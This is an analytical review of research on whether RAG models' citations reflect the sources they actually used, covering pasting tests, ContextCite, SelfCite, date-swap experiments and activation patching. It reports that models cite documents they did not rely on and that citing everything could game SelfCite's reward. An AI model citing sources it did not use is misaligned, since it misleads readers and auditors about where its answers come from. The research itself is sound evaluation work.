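The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. It answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset using five retrieved passages. The researchers took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The added words give no new information, so a model that cites only what it used has no reason to cite that document.

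Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract says that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness, which is too broad. The 57% is the share of cases in which the model cited a document after the phrase was pasted into it, and it appears to include only new answers that repeated the original phrase. It doesn't measure how many of the original citations were unfaithful. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered document as well as the original one.

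*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* reports a stricter version of the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The model had to give exactly one citation per sentence. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then inserted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still available.

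This happened for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set of web pages. Unlike Wallat and colleagues, the study also checked how often the model would cite the same document without the pasted words. This control matters most for documents that the model has already cited for something else. Qwen cited 79% to 90% of these somewhere in its new answer, but it had cited all of them before, so the high rates don't show that the pasted words caused the citations. The 55% for Command R+ may have a similar problem.

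The paper concludes that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions. But the model may well have used the Heath Ledger article the first time. The test shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation, which is good evidence that citations don't reliably record where an answer came from. It can't show how many of the original citations were unfaithful.

The researchers also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents was clearly better at resisting the pasted words. The test would probably have detected an improvement of about 7 percentage points but could have missed a smaller one.

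### ContextCite: removing sources at random

The pasting test looks for citations that are easy to mislead. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ignore the model's own citations and try to measure directly which sources affected a statement. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the documents into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Make at least 32 versions of the documents, leaving out each source with a probability of one half.
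3. For each version, calculate the probability that the model would write the original statement.
4. Fit a formula that predicts this probability from the sources present.

The formula is linear, so each source adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to add up, so the method first converts each probability p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). The formula is then

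logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ is the source's score, and b is the value with no sources. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and so sets many to zero.

Suppose a model has written that Carrow Head went electric in 1934, and it had three sources. Source A is the museum's page, which gives the year. Source B is a newspaper report that work on the lamp began in 1933, and source C describes the keepers' cottages. These probabilities are invented:

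| Sources present | Probability of "1934" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 90% | 2.2 |
| A and C | 80% | 1.4 |
| B and C | 20% | −1.4 |
| C | 10% | −2.2 |

If removing C never makes any difference, the formula that fits these figures is

logit(p) = −2.2 + 3.6 × A + 0.8 × B + 0 × C

The museum's page scores 3.6, the newspaper 0.8 and the cottages 0. With no sources, the model would still write "1934" with a probability of 10%, which is the contribution of its memory. (LASSO's penalty would make the weights slightly smaller.)

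Three sources have only eight possible combinations, but 98 sentences have too many to test. The method can test just some of them because a statement usually depends on a few sentences. If k of the d sources matter, the number of versions needed grows roughly with k × log(d), so it rises slowly as the documents get longer. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 versions were enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions and news summaries with two small open models. Removing the sources ContextCite scored highest lowered the statement's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by the other methods they compared. They also hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked these as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

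A high score doesn't mean the source supports the statement. If a model misreads the harbour board's vote as the change itself, ContextCite should point to the sentence about the vote. That sentence would help someone trace the mistake, but it would be a bad citation.

### Where removal gives the wrong answer

Removing one source at a time fails to show a source's effect when another source contains the same information. Suppose the museum and a newspaper both give 1934, and the probability of that answer is 90% with at least one of them and 10% with neither. Removing only one leaves the probability at 90%, so both appear to have no effect.

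ContextCite does better because a quarter of its versions leave out both pages. Fitted to all four combinations, its formula gives each page a weight of 2.2. But the formula predicts a probability of 96% with both pages and 75% with one, when it would be 90% in both cases. With ten copies, only one version in 1,024 leaves them all out, and a sample of 32 versions would have about a 3% chance of including such a version. Without one, ContextCite would probably score every copy near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing the formula's predictions on a few more versions before trusting the scores.

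Shapley values, an older method from game theory, handle duplicates by adding the sources in many different orders and averaging how much each one changes the result. In each order, the copy added first gets the credit, so two identical pages average half each. *TracLLM* (2025) notes that this takes a great deal of computation when the documents are long. ContextCite also needs a lot of computation, since 32 versions take about 32 times as much as writing the answer once.

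Statements that follow from earlier ones cause another problem. An answer may say that a man was born in 1990 and is therefore 34. When ContextCite removes the document that gave the birth year, the year is still in the answer, so the document may get no credit for the age. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by making "he" refer to someone else.

Removal tests are hardest to interpret when the model learned the fact in training. If its memory alone gives "1934" a probability of 90%, removing the museum's page will hardly matter, so the page gets a low score even if the model did read the year there. Removing one of two copies of the same source has a similarly small effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present the low score as correct because the model didn't rely on the page. However, the score shows only that the model could have produced the year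 without the page.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained small classifiers to recognize from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while running) whether an answer came from memory or from the documents. When either would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of the answers to the documents. This isn't proof, since the classifiers did worse when the answer's words appeared in an unrelated passage. But if they are roughly right, a removal test would miss many cases in which a model used the documents, because it could still have answered from memory without them.

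### SelfCite: removal as a training signal

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal to train a model to cite better. A good citation should be necessary, so removing the cited sentences should lower the probability of the statement. It should also be sufficient, so keeping only those sentences should preserve the probability. If C is all the text the model received and E is the cited part, the two scores for a statement s are

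probability drop = log p(s | C) − log p(s | C without E)

probability hold = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C)

The reward is their sum, in which the first term of one cancels the last term of the other:

reward = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C without E)

With the invented probabilities from the three-source example, the rewards would be:

| Cited sources | Probability with only these | Probability without them | Reward |
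|---|---|---|---|
| A (museum) | 80% | 20% | 1.4 |
| B (newspaper) | 20% | 80% | −1.4 |
| C (cottages) | 10% | 90% | −2.2 |
| A and B | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| A, B and C | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |

The model's own probabilities provide the reward, so the method needs neither human ratings nor an automatic judge. But the last two rows show that also citing the irrelevant page about the cottages does not lower the reward, so a model could learn to cite everything.

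Chuang and colleagues use two safeguards against this. They reject any citation of more than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence. In the training data, when the better citation is also longer, they add random nearby sentences to the worse one, so that length alone doesn't distinguish them. Without this second step, the average citation length across all test sets grew from 106 tokens to 153, and precision on one of them fell from 82.3% to 62.9%.

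The starting model was LongCite-8B, which already cited individual sentences. It generated ten possible citations for each statement, and the system kept the one with the highest reward. This raised citation F1, which combines recall and precision, from 73.8 to 77.5 on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents. Training on 2,000 examples of better and worse citations gave 77.9 without the extra sampling, and combining the two methods gave 79.1. ContextCite scored 68.9 on the same benchmark using 256 versions of each document, though with a different model.

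These scores come from GPT-4o, which judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements, not whether the model had used them. Rewarding use improved support, but the scores don't measure how much more faithful the citations became. The reward also shares ContextCite's difficulty with facts the model already knows. If the model would write "1934" with any documents or none, every citation gets a reward near zero, and the model learns little from training about which page to cite.

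### Changing a fact instead of removing it

When a model may already know the answer, a researcher can make the documents contradict its memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, had models answer questions from five retrieved passages. They replaced a date or other value everywhere in the passages with a false one and asked again. If the museum's page now says 1964, a model that answers "1964" used the page, while one that still answers "1934" used its memory.

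Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. A model with 0.5 billion parameters had the lowest rate. The rate generally rose with size within the Qwen2.5 family, but Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, above that of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

The result also depends on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | From memory, Qwen2.5-7B | From memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
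|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A wildly wrong date presumably conflicts more with everything else the model has learned, so the model rejects it more often. There is therefore no single rate at which a model uses its memory. The test also can't show what the model does when its memory and the page agree, as they do in the Carrow Head example.

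In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the date in the passages and the date from its training, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. This is arguably the most useful answer, because it shows the reader the disagreement. Smaller models almost never answered this way.

The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore couldn't tell the two kinds of claim apart by checking for a citation.

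Abbas and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect the claims from memory. They measured how often each method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, where guessing would give 50%. An automatic judge of whether the cited passage supports the claim did no better than guessing. They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with its memory. That can't explain this result, though it is a good argument about ordinary documents, because they had removed the original date from every passage. In the Qwen2.5-7B test, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claim's date. A competent judge should have rejected them, so the result mainly shows that small entailment models overlook a changed date.

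Removing one passage at a time scored between 54% and 67%, only a little better than guessing. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed date with and without the passages, and averaged 79%. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that even these methods measure the model's knowledge more than its use of the passages, and do not consider their detector accurate enough for practical use.

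### Looking at activations

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B with a method called activation patching. They ran the model twice on the same question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" In one run, the document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. In the other, it was irrelevant. They then copied some of the model's activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to write the opening bracket of a citation or to end the sentence.

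Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The question was worded identically in both runs, so those activations seem to record that the same name appeared in the document. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names and may run in parallel with the process that produces the answer. This fits the pasting tests, where a few matching words could lead the model to add a citation.

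However, they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than the experiment shows. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single short document. In those simple cases, increasing the influence of the parts they had identified recovered over 90% of missing citations. On questions that needed several documents, a similar change raised the share with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%, so the method is far from a practical fix.

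Tests based only on text may also make models look more faithful than they are. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju, 2026) compared text editing with activation patching on the steps in a model's written reasoning, not on citations. Text editing suggested that 88.2% of the steps affected what followed, 11.4 points more than activation patching did on the same items.

The models in these citation experiments are small or date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current commercial products. ContextCite and activation patching need access to a model's probabilities or activations, which companies often don't provide. The tests that paste in words or change dates need only the model's answers, so outsiders could run them on commercial models if they could control the documents.

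### When it matters

As with post-hoc attribution, someone who only wants to check the year has little reason to care whether the model used the page. Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a page can't properly confirm a claim that didn't come from it. But the page's value as evidence depends on how the museum knows the year, whether or not the model read the page.

Faithfulness matters more when someone uses the citation to judge the model's reasoning. For example, a court or auditor might take a cited law as the reason for a decision. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven open models on legal tasks by keeping the facts the same and swapping the law or other legal category the model was asked about. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters. The facts clearly raise the right to private life but not the ban on torture, so a model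 that applies the named law should usually reach different verdicts under the two.

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of cases. On human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed in only 30.0% to 76.7% of cases after the swap. These figures don't directly measure unfaithfulness, since two laws can lead to the same verdict. On another task the verdict changed at most 21.7% of the time, but the researchers only replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text in place, so a model that understood the text could reasonably give the same answer. The results are also imprecise, because each test had about 30 cases. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a named law as proof of how the model decided.

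Faithfulness also matters when users expect the model to follow a corrected document. If a hospital changes a dose in its guidelines, a model that answers from memory may give the old dose and cite the new page. A reader would have to open the page to find out that the citation doesn't support the answer. The closest evidence is the test with small changes to dates, since a typical correction might change 1931 to 1934. In that test, Qwen2.5-14B kept the old date in about 1 case in 12.
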